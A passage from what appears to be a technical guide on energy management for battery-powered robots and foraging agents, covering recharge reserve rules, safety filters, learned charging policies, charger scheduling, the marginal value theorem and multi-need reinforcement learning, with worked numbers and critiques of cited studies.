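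The score also depends on whether the designer transforms the deviation at each step or the total. Smith and colleagues apply their functions to the agent's predicted total for each objective. Over two steps, deviations of 3 and 3 have the same total as deviations of 0 and 6, so this method scores them equally. Squaring each deviation before adding gives 18 for the first sequence and 36 for the second. A motor that shuts down at a certain temperature can keep running through the first sequence but shut down during the second, so for heat the designer should apply the transformation at each step.

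## Deciding when to recharge

Most battery-powered robots have a job to do and a dock where they can charge. A well-chosen objective gives such a robot a reason to recharge, but the robot still has to leave for the dock while it has enough charge to get there.

### The reserve rule

The simplest rule is to keep working until the remaining charge only just covers the trip to the dock plus a margin. For a loaded Go2 that is 500 metres from its dock, the trip takes 521 seconds at 142 watts:

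142 W × (521 ÷ 3,600) h ≈ 21 Wh

A robot 500 metres from its dock needs about 5 per cent of its battery to return. Because this reserve depends on distance, the robot should recompute it while moving. With a fixed threshold of 20 per cent, the robot would turn back from 500 metres with four times the charge it needs, but would run out of power on the way back from 3 kilometres, where the trip takes 30 per cent. Before accepting a job, the robot should also check that it has enough charge for the job and for the trip to the dock from wherever the job ends.

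The trip won't always take 21 watt-hours, because grass, slopes and detours change how much energy the robot uses. Suppose its energy use follows a normal distribution around that average, with a standard deviation of 3 watt-hours. A reserve of 28 watt-hours is then too small on about 1 per cent of trips, and a reserve of 30 on about 0.13 per cent. A Go2 that works and recharges around the clock makes about four trips a day, so it would run out of power on the way roughly every three weeks with the smaller reserve and every five or six months with the larger one. The larger reserve takes up an extra half a per cent of the battery. Real delays are less regular than this, since a locked door can double the length of a trip that usually varies by a few per cent.

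A busy dock can matter much more than terrain. If another Go2 has just plugged in, it may occupy the dock for 156 minutes. Waiting that long at the quiescent power of 44 watts uses 114 watt-hours, which is 28 per cent of the battery and more than five times the energy used by the trip. Letting robots reserve a charging slot, or switch off most of their electronics while they wait, is usually better than keeping that much energy in reserve.

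The farther away the dock is, the more a given margin reduces the work per charge. At 500 metres, the round trip uses 10 per cent of the battery and leaves 90 per cent for work, so a margin of 10 percentage points reduces the work by a ninth. At 3 kilometres, the round trip uses 60 per cent and leaves 40 per cent, so the same margin reduces the work by a quarter.

*Methods for Stochastic Collection and Replenishment (SCAR) optimisation for persistent autonomy* (Palmer, Hill and Scheding, 2016) criticises an earlier scheduling method for using arbitrary safety margins that ignore the risk of each task. It also distinguishes between soft and hard deadlines. A ground vehicle that runs out of fuel and stops safely loses only working time, whereas a drone that runs out in flight is lost. A 1 per cent risk of running out on each trip can therefore be reasonable for the ground vehicle but not for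 the drone.

### Computing a safe level for every place

When the outcome of a robot's trip back to its charger is uncertain, a planner can compute in advance how much energy the robot needs in reserve at each place. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020) introduced a model for this, the consumption Markov decision process, in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*. The model lists the states a robot can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability of each outcome and the energy each action uses. It also includes the battery's capacity and marks the "reload states" where the robot can recharge.

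In essence, the least charge that guarantees a safe return from a place is:

need(place) = the smallest value, over all actions, of [energy for the action + largest need among the places it may lead to]

The need is zero at a charger. The planner repeats this calculation until the values stop changing. A place is unsafe at any charge if its need exceeds the battery's capacity.

Suppose a robot can go home by a short route with a door that is locked one time in 50. The trip takes 21 watt-hours if the door is open and 45 if the robot has to turn back and go round. A longer route takes 35 watt-hours and is always open. The robot therefore needs at least 35 watt-hours to be sure of getting home. With 45 or more it can safely try the short route, but with less than that it has to take the long one. Blahoudek and colleagues prove that a strategy of this form is always enough. For each place, the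 strategy divides the possible charge levels into a limited number of intervals and assigns one action to each, so it amounts to a table of thresholds that differ from place to place.

The model can also guarantee that the work gets done. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek et al., 2021) gives an example in which the agent's battery holds 20 units. From one state, the agent can reach a charger using 2 units or try to reach its target. A failed try and the return to the charger use 10 units in total. If the agent tries for the target when it has at least 10 units and recharges otherwise, its battery never runs out, however many tries fail. Because each try has a fixed chance of success, the agent also eventually reaches the target with probability 1, although the time this takes is unpredictable.

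A planner could instead treat every combination of place and charge level as a separate state. With 10,000 places and a battery divided into steps of 1 watt-hour, that gives about 4 million states, and steps of 0.1 watt-hours give ten times as many. The running time of Blahoudek and colleagues' algorithm grows only with the number of digits in the battery's capacity. They tested it on models that included an electric vehicle driving through Manhattan.

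These guarantees hold only in the model, which assumes that charging is instant and always complete. The model therefore has no queues, although a designer can approximate one by adding a waiting step before the reload state that uses the worst-case 114 watt-hours. Each action also uses a fixed amount of energy, so the designer has to enter a pessimistic figure for rough ground. The calculation treats a door that is locked once in a million trips the same as one that is locked every other day. A larger battery also can't replace a charger. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (2021) gives an example of a route that never passes a reload state and therefore fails with any finite capacity.

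### A filter that overrides the task

A safety filter leaves the task controller in charge until the battery runs low, then changes its commands as little as possible. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, build one from a control barrier function, the kind of condition that earlier limited how fast a motor may warm. With s as the state of charge, the barrier is:

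h₁ = (s_max − s)(s − s_min)

It is positive while the charge lies between its two limits and zero at either one. In their model the battery drains at the worst-case rate however the robot moves, so a steering command can't change the drain immediately. It changes the robot's position, and the position determines whether the battery charges. The filter therefore needs a second function, which includes the rate at which the first is changing:

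h₂ = (s_max + s_min − 2s) × ds/dt + κ₁h₁

The command has to satisfy:

dh₂/dt + κ₂h₂ ≥ 0

At every moment, the program picks the command that meets this condition and is closest to the task's command. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how late the filter may act. Near the lower limit, h₂ ≥ 0 approximately means ds/dt ≥ −κ₁(s − s_min), so the battery can drain only slowly when little charge is left.

The condition does not include the distance to the charger. A loaded Go2 drains at 34 per cent per hour. With limits of 10 and 100 per cent and κ₁ at 2 per hour, h₂ becomes negative when the charge falls below about 24 per cent, unless the robot is already charging. That threshold is the same whether the robot is 50 metres or 3 kilometres from the charger. The filter steers the robot up the slope of a "charging field", a function of position that is high at the chargers. Notomista and Egerstedt model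 charging stations as bumps in the field. Far from a bump the field is flat, so the steering term is zero and no command can affect the condition.

The filter also fails when no path to the charger remains. The slope of the field can lead through a wall, and the energy condition doesn't account for obstacles or docks occupied by other robots. The calculation may also require a speed that the motors can't reach. Notomista and Egerstedt allow some slack in a separate condition that keeps the robot at the charger until its battery is full, but they allow none in the barrier itself. If no command satisfies the barrier condition, the calculation has no solution, so the designer must decide beforehand what the robot will do. Usually it should stop somewhere safe and call for help. At 5 per cent charge, a Go2 with its electronics on has about 28 minutes to do so.

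One remedy is to turn the reserve rule into the barrier:

h = s − s_min − (fraction of charge needed to reach the dock by the shortest open path)

The filter then brings the robot home earlier when it is farther away or has to go around obstacles, as long as a path planner keeps the last term up to date. If a door closes, the required charge may jump and immediately make h negative, and no filter can undo that.

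Notomista and Egerstedt tested their version on seven wheeled robots that spread out to monitor the floor of the Robotarium, a remotely operated laboratory at Georgia Tech. The robots left their positions to recharge at chargers along one edge, and their measured charge stayed within the limits. But the floor measures 4.5 by 3.5 metres, so no robot was ever more than 6 metres from a charger. In a separate simulation, the condition that requires a full recharge made the robot visit chargers less often, so the filter changed the task's commands less in total.

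### Learning when to charge

The reserve rule gives the last moment at which a robot can safely leave for the dock, but leaving earlier is often better. If the dock is free and no parcels are waiting, a robot at 60 per cent charge loses nothing by charging. A learned policy can account for such circumstances. In *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026), the policy scores each candidate station using signals for the vehicle's urgency, the detour to the station and the station's congestion. It scores the option of not charging in the same way and picks the option with the highest score, so nobody has to set a threshold by hand. However, a learned policy does not guarantee that the vehicle will charge in time. If it scores the options badly, the vehicle can drive past the last station it could have reached.

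*Deep Recurrent Q-learning for Energy-constrained Coverage with a Mobile Robot* (Zellner, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it can be to learn even the basic trade-off between working and recharging. A simulated robot had to visit every free cell of a 16 by 16 grid with several chargers. A full battery lasted 80 moves. The learning program estimated the value of each move with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. In 7,000 training episodes on each of three maps, the robot covered the whole grid 744, 1,081 and 1,091 times, but only 9, 7 and 16 times without running empty. With a network that had no memory, it never covered the grid without running empty. Battery size made a large difference. On the first map, the robot fully succeeded in 1 episode with 64 moves per charge and in 55 episodes with 96.

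The reward explains part of the difficulty. An empty battery didn't stop the robot but only reduced its reward:

| Move | Battery not overdrawn | Battery overdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| To a new cell | 1.05 | −0.50 |
| To a cell already visited | −0.45 | −2.00 |

The penalty for driving back to a charger over ground the agent had already covered was 0.45 per move, only slightly less than the 0.50 for exploring on an empty battery. The bonus of 200 for a perfect episode did little to encourage recharging, because with the discount factor γ at 0.9, it was worth only about 1 from 50 moves away. Ending the episode when the battery ran out and using a higher γ would have made the need to recharge much clearer.

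Zellner and colleagues kept the best route found in training as their solution, so their method searches for one route on a known map and does not test a policy in new places. The route was also long. The best successful episode on the first map had a total reward of −339, which, by the reward formula, requires well over 1,000 moves to cells the robot had already visited. The study compared its network only with another network, but a fixed plan could do better on an open grid. No cell is more than 30 moves from a charger in the corner, so the robot can drive out, sweep 20 new cells and return on one charge of 80 moves. It would finish in 13 charges, or at most 1,040 moves.

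### Learned policies against thresholds

Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025) ran a stronger test in *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*. They simulated a real warehouse for paper products with 40 robots, 3 chargers and 400,000 orders over 89 days. After each transport job, the policy chose whether the robot should charge and up to what level. They trained the policy on four weeks of orders and tested it on the remaining weeks.

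Timing matters in this warehouse because chargers are scarce. A charger refills a 52 ampere-hour battery in half an hour, and a moving robot uses 10 ampere-hours per hour without a load and 15 with one. Three chargers can keep only about 25 robots in constant motion, so the fleet has to store charge in quiet hours. The threshold rules sent a robot to charge when its battery fell to 20 per cent. Rules that always charged it to 80 per cent or more led to long queues of orders, while short charges kept more robots available.

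Bischoff and colleagues trained policies with four rewards. They also tried an "interrupt" rule, which ends charging for robots above 50 per cent charge when orders are waiting and no robot is free. The table gives the average time from an order's arrival to its completion.

| Charging strategy | Without interrupt rule | With interrupt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold rule | 702 s | 628 s |
| Learned, rewarded for low service time | 4,898 s | 5,027 s |
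| Learned, rewarded for short queues | 675 s | 602 s |
| Learned, rewarded for both and for free robots | 589 s | 582 s |
| Learned, rewarded for sensible charging, full charges only | 720 s | 582 s |

Rewarding the policy directly for the goal gave by far the worst result. The reward was the average service time over all orders completed so far, so after 30,000 orders, delaying one order by 1,000 seconds changed it by only about 0.03 seconds. That probably left the policy with almost no information about which decisions were good. Queue length, by contrast, changes within minutes of a bad decision.

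The best learned policy was 16 per cent faster than the best threshold rule without interruptions, and 7 per cent faster with them. Adding the interrupt rule to the thresholds saved 74 seconds, and then replacing the thresholds with a learned policy saved another 46. A slightly better rule may therefore provide much of the advantage that a learned policy has over a crude rule. The last policy in the table was trained with interruptions, and without them it did worse than the thresholds.

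The comparison favours learning in some ways. The threshold rules let a robot work until its charge fell to 20 per cent, while the learned policies could send it to charge at any level above that. Bischoff and colleagues varied the upper threshold but not the lower one. They also tested a rule that charges robots whenever a charger is free and no work is waiting, but its target was always a full battery, and it performed badly without interruptions. A fairer comparison would tune both thresholds on the same four training weeks. Robots also travelled further under the learned policies, about 140 kilometres each compared with 132 under the best threshold rule without interruptions, which adds wear that the simulation doesn't count.

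The study also can't show whether a learned policy avoids stranding, because the program forced every robot at or below 20 per cent to charge. This design is sensible for a real fleet because it combines a fixed rule that protects the reserve with a learned policy for choosing when to charge above it. A single robot with its own dock has much less to gain from learning, since it has no queue to avoid. It needs a good reserve rule and perhaps a second rule to charge when it has no work.

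### Robots that share chargers

If each robot follows a fixed cycle, the number of chargers must be at least the sum, over all robots, of:

charging time ÷ (charging time + working time)

The Go2 spends 47% of each cycle charging, so two robots can share one charger only if they charge at different times. If both start with full batteries, both return after 174 minutes and one has to wait 156 minutes while the other charges. Starting one with a partly charged battery avoids the wait, though the charger is free for only 18 minutes in every 330.

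Kumar, Lee and colleagues (2024) compute such starting charges in *The Persistent Robot Charging Problem for Long-Duration Autonomy* with integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices. In one simulation with seven drones and two chargers, the program selected three drones and gave them a schedule that repeated every 36 minutes. Each cycle provided 58 minutes of flying in total, so on average 1.6 drones were in the air. The other four drones stayed on the ground because the schedule includes a drone only if a charger will be free whenever it returns.

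The schedule included safety margins of 1, 2 and 4 minutes. When one drone arrived 2 minutes late, its next slot in the original schedule was at minute 10, but the program found it a free charger at minute 3 without moving any other drone's slot. The method requires full charges and full discharges, so it can't use the short charges that helped in the warehouse.

Chargers can also travel to the robots. In *Mobile Recharger Path Planning and Recharge Scheduling in a Multi-Robot Environment*, Kundu and Saha (2021) planned routes for up to three mobile chargers serving up to eight working robots. Their plans were about 13 to 44 per cent more efficient than those of a greedy rule, where efficiency is the share of time the working robots don't spend waiting for a charger. The model assumes that waiting uses no energy and that the mobile chargers never need to recharge. Palmer and colleagues drop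 the second assumption in their work on supply vehicles for mines and farms. They also let speeds and consumption vary, and compute a new schedule after every delivery so that one late vehicle doesn't disrupt the rest of the plan.

### What faults look like in the logs

A log of position, charge and docking times is enough to find most charging faults. If a robot stays near its dock and the log shows its charge repeatedly rising and falling slightly just above the threshold, the usual cause is a single threshold for both starting and stopping charging. A Go2 that goes to charge at 20 per cent and leaves at 21 has enough energy to walk about 100 metres, so it can't get more than 50 metres away. Separate thresholds, such as 20 and 80 per cent, fix this. If the robot stays near its dock with a full battery, the threshold isn't the cause, and the designer should check whether the penalty for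 low charge outweighs the reward for work.

A robot that charges too often will frequently reach its dock with a high charge. If it works 500 metres from the dock and returns at 80 per cent each time, it uses half its energy on the round trip. A bonus for docking can cause frequent charging, and so can a reserve that assumes a long queue. But frequent charging isn't always a fault, as the warehouse results show, so the designer should compare the work done per day before changing anything.

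Where robots run out of charge helps identify the cause. If they are stranded all over the work area, the policy probably never learned to value charge, perhaps because γ is too low or the policy can't observe the battery. If they cluster just short of the dock, they turned back to recharge but underestimated the energy they needed. An ageing battery causes this error. Once a Go2 pack has lost a fifth of its capacity, a reading of 5 per cent means 16.5 watt-hours instead of 20.6. A robot that heads for the dock from 500 metres away at that reading stops about 100 metres short.

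A designer can look for such places before any robot gets stuck. *Path Planning through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) calculates the share of positions from which the current policy leads to a charging station, and uses the result to decide when to retrain. Because the check follows the two best actions at each position, it can count a position as safe even if a robot that always takes the best action would not reach a station from there. A stricter version follows only the actions the robot would take and deducts the energy each one uses. Running it from every position at several charge levels gives a map of where the robot would run out of energy, which the designer can compare with the reserve rule.

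## Building and scoring a foraging task

Unlike a fixed charging dock, most food sources run out, so a forager has to decide when to leave one and travel to the next. Ecologists use optimal foraging theory to calculate which choices would bring an animal the most food or energy for its time, and then compare real animals' behaviour with the result. The designer of a simple foraging task can test a simulated agent the same way, by calculating the best behaviour and measuring how far the agent is from it. For most learning tasks, nobody knows the best possible score, so an experiment can only show that one agent beats another.

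### When to leave a patch

The standard problem puts food in patches with nothing in between. The longer a forager stays in a patch, the more slowly it finds food there. If it collects G(t) units in t seconds and then travels for τ seconds to a fresh patch, its average rate is:

R(t) = G(t) ÷ (t + τ)

At the best t, the slope of R is zero, which gives:

G′(t) = G(t) ÷ (t + τ)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the patch yields food after t seconds, and the right-hand side is the average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. This is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. A forager should leave when the patch's current rate falls to that average, because each additional second in the patch would then lower the average.

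Take a patch with G(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/10)). It holds 10 units and yields 1 unit per second at first. The condition becomes:

t + τ = 10(e^(t/10) − 1)

The solution rises from about 11.5 seconds with 10 seconds of travel to about 19.4 seconds with 40, because a longer journey lowers the average rate and makes a half-empty patch worth more by comparison.

Energy use changes the answer only if travelling and harvesting cost different amounts. If harvesting uses c units per second and travelling uses c + 0.1, the net rate is:

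(G(t) − 0.1τ) ÷ (t + τ) − c

The common energy use c lowers the net rate equally for every length of stay, so it doesn't affect the choice of how long to stay, but the extra energy used in travel does. The last net rate in the table leaves out c.

| Case | Best stay | Food per patch | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s of travel | 11.5 s | 6.8 | 0.32 per second |
| 40 s of travel | 19.4 s | 8.6 | 0.14 per second |
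| 10 s of travel at 0.1 extra per second | 13.0 s | 7.3 | 0.27 per second, net |

If patches differ, the forager should leave each one when its intake rate falls to the same level, rather than after the same time. Suppose half the patches hold 10 units and half hold 5, each initially yields a tenth of its contents per second, and travel takes 10 seconds. The best stays are about 14.1 seconds in a rich patch and 7.1 in a poor one. The forager should stay longer in a rich patch here than it would if all patches were rich, because the next patch may be poor.

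The theorem also applies to a charger that slows down as the battery fills. With the 200-watt charger that tapers above 80 per cent, the loaded Go2 spends the largest share of its time working if it maximises the energy it gains, net of the round trip, per unit of time spent charging and travelling. If it arrives empty, it should unplug at about 85 per cent charge when the work site is 500 metres away, and at about 96 per cent when the site is 3 kilometres away.

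A score should include both how long the agent stays in a patch and its rate of intake. The rate changes little near the optimal stay, so an agent can follow the wrong rule and still collect nearly the maximum. With 10 seconds of travel, a forager that stays 15 seconds instead of the optimal 11.5 gets 98 per cent of the best rate, and one that stays 20 seconds gets 91 per cent.

### Designing the patches

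The designer first has to decide when a patch refills. If it refills as soon as the agent steps out, the agent can hop back and forth across the edge and never travel. One way to prevent this is to refill a patch only when the agent enters another one.

Gradual regrowth is closer to nature, and the best length of stay can still be calculated. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) models a forager that rotates between equally rich patches that regrow while it is away. The best stay satisfies the same equation as before, however fast the patches regrow. A partly regrown patch starts at a lower rate, but the average rate falls by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

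How fast patches regrow affects how much of the world the forager sees. When patches recover quickly, a forager rewarded only for food does best by returning to the first rich patch it finds and ignoring the rest. In a world of ten patches, four of them rich, it would visit 2.2 patches on average before settling. A designer who wants the agent to explore therefore needs slow regrowth or a separate reward for exploring.

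The agent's observations matter as much as the contents of the patches. If a patch's colour shows its current food rate, the agent only has to learn the rate at which to leave. If food arrives in separate items at random intervals, the agent has to work out whether a long gap means a poor patch or bad luck. Kilpatrick and El Hady compared two simple rules for this case with an ideal forager that knows each patch's richness on arrival. When all patches were alike, leaving after a fixed number of items earned 99.9 per cent of the ideal intake. As patches became more varied, its intake fell to 27 per cent of the ideal. Leaving after a fixed time without food earned about 89 per cent throughout, and it became the better rule once rich and poor patches differed from the mean by more than about 24 per cent.

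Finding a good rule can be much harder than following one. In a world with two patch types, the best rule based only on the number of items found and the time since the last find earned 95.3 per cent of the ideal. An agent that learned such a rule by trial and error reached only 74 to 80 per cent. An agent that tracked how likely each patch was to be rich reached 95 to 96 per cent.

### When the theorem is the wrong benchmark

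The theorem assumes that the forager wants the highest long-run average, knows what that average is, and finds food more slowly the longer it stays in a patch. Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil point out in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem* that it also doesn't model where the patches are. If some patches are close together, the best time to leave depends on which one comes next.

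Most learning agents maximise a discounted sum instead of an average, and discounting makes it right to stay longer. Let r be the reward for one more step in the patch and V the discounted value of arriving at a fresh one. Leaving now is worth γ^τ × V. Staying one more step is worth r + γ × γ^τ × V, so the agent should leave when:

r < (1 − γ) × γ^τ × V

In the example with 10 seconds of travel, the best length of stay in a patch rises from 11.5 seconds to 11.9 if γ is 0.99 per second, and to 16.9 if γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.9, food after the journey counts for so much less that the agent should nearly empty the patch before leaving.

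A starving agent should depart from the theorem for another reason. If it doesn't have enough energy to reach the next patch, it has to stay as long as its current patch gives it more than it uses, even if the rate is below average. It may also have to gamble. Suppose an agent has 4 units and dies at nightfall unless it has at least 10. One patch gives 5 units for certain, and another gives 10 or nothing with equal chance. The agent ends with 9 units and dies if it chooses the certain patch, but survives half the time if it gambles. If it starts with 6 units, it always survives by choosing the certain patch, which brings it to 11, and dies half the time if it gambles.

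Under the energy-budget rule, a forager on course to meet its energy needs should avoid risk, and one that is falling short should seek it. In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981), small songbirds chose between a constant and a variable food reward with the same average. They preferred the constant reward when they were gaining energy faster than a full day's needs required, and the variable one when they were gaining it too slowly. According to *On the origin of risk sensitivity*, a later review of the rule, both evidence and theory have challenged it, and a version in which risk-taking changes gradually fits better.

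A drive-reduction reward can favor the wrong choice in this task. With a squared drive and a set point of 10, the agent with 4 units earns 35 points from the certain patch and at most 18 on average from the gamble. It will choose the certain patch, which leads to certain death, unless the designer penalizes death enough to outweigh the difference.

### Deep agents in a patch world

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, tested whether agents trained by trial and error would forage roughly as the theorem predicts. The world was a flat square, 32 metres across, with two dome-shaped patches. Reward inside a patch fell by about 1 per cent per step, and the patch darkened from white to black as it emptied. Entering one patch refilled the other. The agents sensed distance and colour through simulated laser beams, and a recurrent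 network gave them memory.

The group trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each. The distance to the patches varied between episodes. In tests at four distances, the agents stayed in a patch for 122 steps on average and took 58 steps to reach the next. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre of distance, a change in the direction the theorem predicts.

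The agents also stayed too long, by an average of 15.8 steps. Those with discount factors closer to 1 overstayed less, as expected if discounting is the cause. Wispinski and colleagues then simulated the best departure time for each combination of discount factor and travel time. Compared with these times, the agents' average error was 0.9 steps, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

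That average understates the agents' errors, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agents stayed too long when the patches were near and left too early when they were farthest away, so they adjusted to distance less than they should have. The first benchmark was also lenient because it used the average reward that each agent actually earned. An agent that forages badly has a low average, which makes a late departure look correct. With 58 steps of travel, the formula gives a best stay of about 91 steps, roughly 31 fewer than the agents' average. The discounted benchmark doesn't have this problem, but it uses the agent's own travel time, so it doesn't penalize an agent for walking in circles between patches.

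Varying the discount factor is a useful control because the world and the learning method stayed the same. With only three agents per setting, the comparison supports discounting as a major cause of overstaying but can't show that discounting is the only cause. The test distances were all within the training range, so the results give little evidence about how the agents would behave in unfamiliar worlds.

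Wispinski and colleagues also examined one trained agent's network. One unit's activity rose faster before early departures than before late ones, much like that of nerve cells recorded in foraging monkeys. When travel took longer, the unit's activity covered a wider range before the agent left, but it didn't rise more slowly, whereas the activity of the monkeys' cells did. One unit chosen from 256 is weak evidence that the agent and animals decide in the same way.

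### Does a world model help?

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what an agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this ability to predict, rather than reward maximisation alone, leads agents to leave patches at the right time. They compared DreamerV2, which trains its policy on sequences generated by a world model, with PPO and R2D2, two widely used methods that don't have a world model.

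The agents moved through a two-dimensional world with two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. Reward decayed at the same rate as in Wispinski and colleagues' world, and colour again showed how much reward was left. The best stay in a patch, by the marginal value theorem, was 24 steps on the map with the closest patches and 40 on the map with the farthest. The group trained each method three times, for 1.5 million steps each time, and then ran the best policy from training 25 times on each map.

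DreamerV2's stays were close to the calculated values on all four maps, though usually slightly too long. PPO stayed far too long on every map, and longest on the map where it should have stayed the shortest time. It also wandered between patches and collected less. R2D2 didn't learn the task, so the group left it out of the tests.

All three methods used the same maps, images and number of training steps, so differences in the task can't explain the result. But the methods differ in much more than the world model, including how often they reuse past experience and how many updates they make. The group didn't tune any of them. It also didn't state PPO's discount factor, but at the common value of 0.99, discounting would have extended the best stay by only about 3 steps.

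Some of PPO's overstaying may have been sensible given its poor navigation. The benchmark assumes that an agent moves in a straight line, one square per step. If an agent takes 30 steps to cross a 3-square gap instead of 3, its best stay rises from 24 steps to about 69. PPO's main fault could therefore have been poor navigation, with late departures as a consequence.

Wispinski and colleagues' agents had no world model and still came close to the discounted optimum, after 80 times as many training steps. An agent therefore doesn't need a world model to leave patches at good times, though having one may speed up learning. DreamerV2's imagined sequences were only 15 steps long, less than one stay in a patch, so it also relied on a learned estimate of later reward, much as methods without a world model do. A better test would train the same network with and without imagined sequences until both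 versions stopped improving.

Anyone repeating the experiment should check the reward scale. The paper gives the starting reward as 30, citing Wispinski and colleagues, who used 1/30. The scale doesn't change how long it is best to stay in a patch, but DreamerV2 passed rewards through a function that maps every value above 3 to almost exactly 1. With a starting reward of 30, the transformed rewards from a fresh patch and from one occupied for 200 steps would have been nearly identical, so the 30 is probably an error.

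### Balancing two foods

With two foods, collecting as much as possible is no longer the best behaviour. Nutritional biologists let an animal choose freely between foods and measure how much of each nutrient it eats, which they call its intake target. They then give it a single unbalanced food and observe how it compromises.

Suppose the target is 10 units each of a red and a blue nutrient, and the only food contains three parts red to one part blue. Biologists have described three rules of compromise:

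| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near the target as possible | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance: make the excess of one equal the shortage of the other | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction: meet the target for one nutrient (here blue) and ignore the other | 30 | 10 |

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains foraging strategies* (2023), Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three with simulated agents that earned reward for reducing their drive. The agents differed only in their metabolism. In the first version, each nutrient drained separately. In the second, the body converted any excess of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other. In the third, the red level stayed at its set point whatever the agent ate.

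In their fuller report, Yoshida and colleagues trained the four-legged animal introduced earlier on pure red and pure blue food. They then stopped all learning and tested it on mixtures ranging from one part red and four parts blue to the reverse, with every food item in a session having the same mixture. They ran 20 sessions of 8,000 steps on each mixture and added up what the animal ate. The totals were close to the curve for the matching rule.

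Because the reward, body and learning method were the same in all three cases, the differences must come from the metabolism. The match with the rules is less surprising than it looks, because minimising the squared distance from a set point is the closest-distance rule, and converting excess into shortage makes the two equal by arithmetic. The experiment shows that agents can learn the movements needed to carry out a rule the designer has built into the body, but not that learning produces the rules or that animals follow them for the same reason.

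In a second experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the first metabolism and changed the weights in the drive. As they raised the weight on blue from 1 to 16 times the weight on red, the agents moved from the closest-distance rule towards ignoring red. A designer can therefore set the compromise between red and blue without redesigning the metabolism. In the example above, a ratio of 16 would give 22.8 units of red and 7.6 of blue.

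The group counted only sessions in which the animal survived all 8,000 steps, which may hide failures on the most unbalanced diets. Longer sessions would have revealed more failures, because in the first metabolism the body can get rid of an excess only by using it up. On a diet of four parts red to one part blue, an animal that starts at its set point can't survive beyond about 11,100 steps, however well it eats. A designer who wants to study a stable compromise should let the body excrete what it doesn't need.

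### Common faults

Overstaying has several causes that call for different remedies. If retraining the agent with a higher γ shortens its stay, discounting is at least part of the problem. If the agent sits in an empty patch, it may be underestimating how quickly food runs out. Kilpatrick and El Hady's model-based forager never left when it underestimated depletion too much, because it kept waiting for food that didn't exist. Overestimating depletion only made it leave too early.

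An agent in an unfamiliar world may also have good reason to overstay, because it is still learning how rich the patches are. The designer should therefore score early and late visits separately. If only the early stays are too long, the agent was probably still learning.

Memorised layouts are harder to notice, because the agent scores well until something changes. Fonseca and colleagues tested their agents on the same four maps used in training, so a policy could have learned a fixed routine for each. Yoshida and colleagues found a learned habit of this kind in their nutrition study. When the animal was short of blue, it kept collecting blue balls, as it had in training, even though on some diets those balls now contained mostly red. It therefore ate more red than the closest-distance rule allows.

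Doubling the decay rate is a simple test for memorisation. In a world like Wispinski and colleagues', with 58 steps of travel, the best length of stay without discounting falls from 91 steps to 61. An agent that has memorised how long to stay will still leave after 91 steps, and one that has memorised the colour at which to leave will leave after 46. To leave after 61, an agent has to take the new average reward rate into account. It may need several visits to learn that rate, so the test has to run for more than one or two patches.

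Neither patch experiment subtracted the energy agents used to move, so their scores measure food collected, not net energy. This can reward the wrong gait as well as the wrong departure time. Suppose an agent can walk to the next patch in 10 seconds using 1 unit of energy or sprint there in 5 seconds using 3 units, and harvesting uses no energy. If the reward counts only food, sprinting scores higher, at 0.42 units per second compared with 0.32 for walking. But sprinting nets only 0.20 units per second, a quarter less than the 0.27 the agent could net by walking and staying in each patch for 13 seconds. Subtracting all the energy the body uses from the reward fixes this if food and energy are measured in the same units.

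## Training an agent to survive with several needs at once

The simulated animal in Yoshida and colleagues' nutrition study could look for both of its foods in the same enclosure. A robot that needs charge, cooling and spare parts may have to visit three different rooms, and its other needs grow while it is in one of them.

Needs also change at different speeds. A loaded Go2 empties its battery in about three hours, its motors heat up in under half an hour, and its bearings wear over months. A robot whose policy always put the fastest-changing need first would spend all day resting its hot motors and never reach the parts store for new bearings.

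Meeting one need can worsen another, for example if the charger is in a hot room. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues give fever as a biological example. Fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps clear an infection, which reduces the total deviation over time. An agent learns to accept such a temporary deviation only if its discount factor γ is high enough to give the later benefit sufficient weight. Having several needs also makes exploration harder, since an agent that has found water must keep returning to it while searching for food.

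### The two-resource problem

The simplest case has two resources in two places. Suppose an agent has a store of food and a store of water, each holding up to 100 units. Both stores fall by 1 unit per step. Standing at a source adds 5 units per step to the matching store, and the two sources are 20 steps apart.

The obvious rule of refilling whichever store is lower can make an agent spend most of its time walking. For example, an agent that starts at the food source with 60 units in each store eats for one step. Water is then lower, so the agent walks to the water, drinks for two steps until food is lower, and walks back. It continues this way, spending 68 steps walking and 7 eating or drinking, and dies of hunger on the 75th step, compared with the 60 steps it would have lived without eating or drinking.

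Researchers call this failure dithering. The agent has to stay at each source long enough to make up for the walking. If it stays for n steps at each, a full cycle takes 2(n + 20) steps and uses that many units of each store, while each visit adds 5n units. It can keep going only if:

5n ≥ 2(n + 20)

The shortest sustainable visit is therefore 14 steps. Visits longer than 60 steps are also fatal, because the other store has to last through the visit and both walks.

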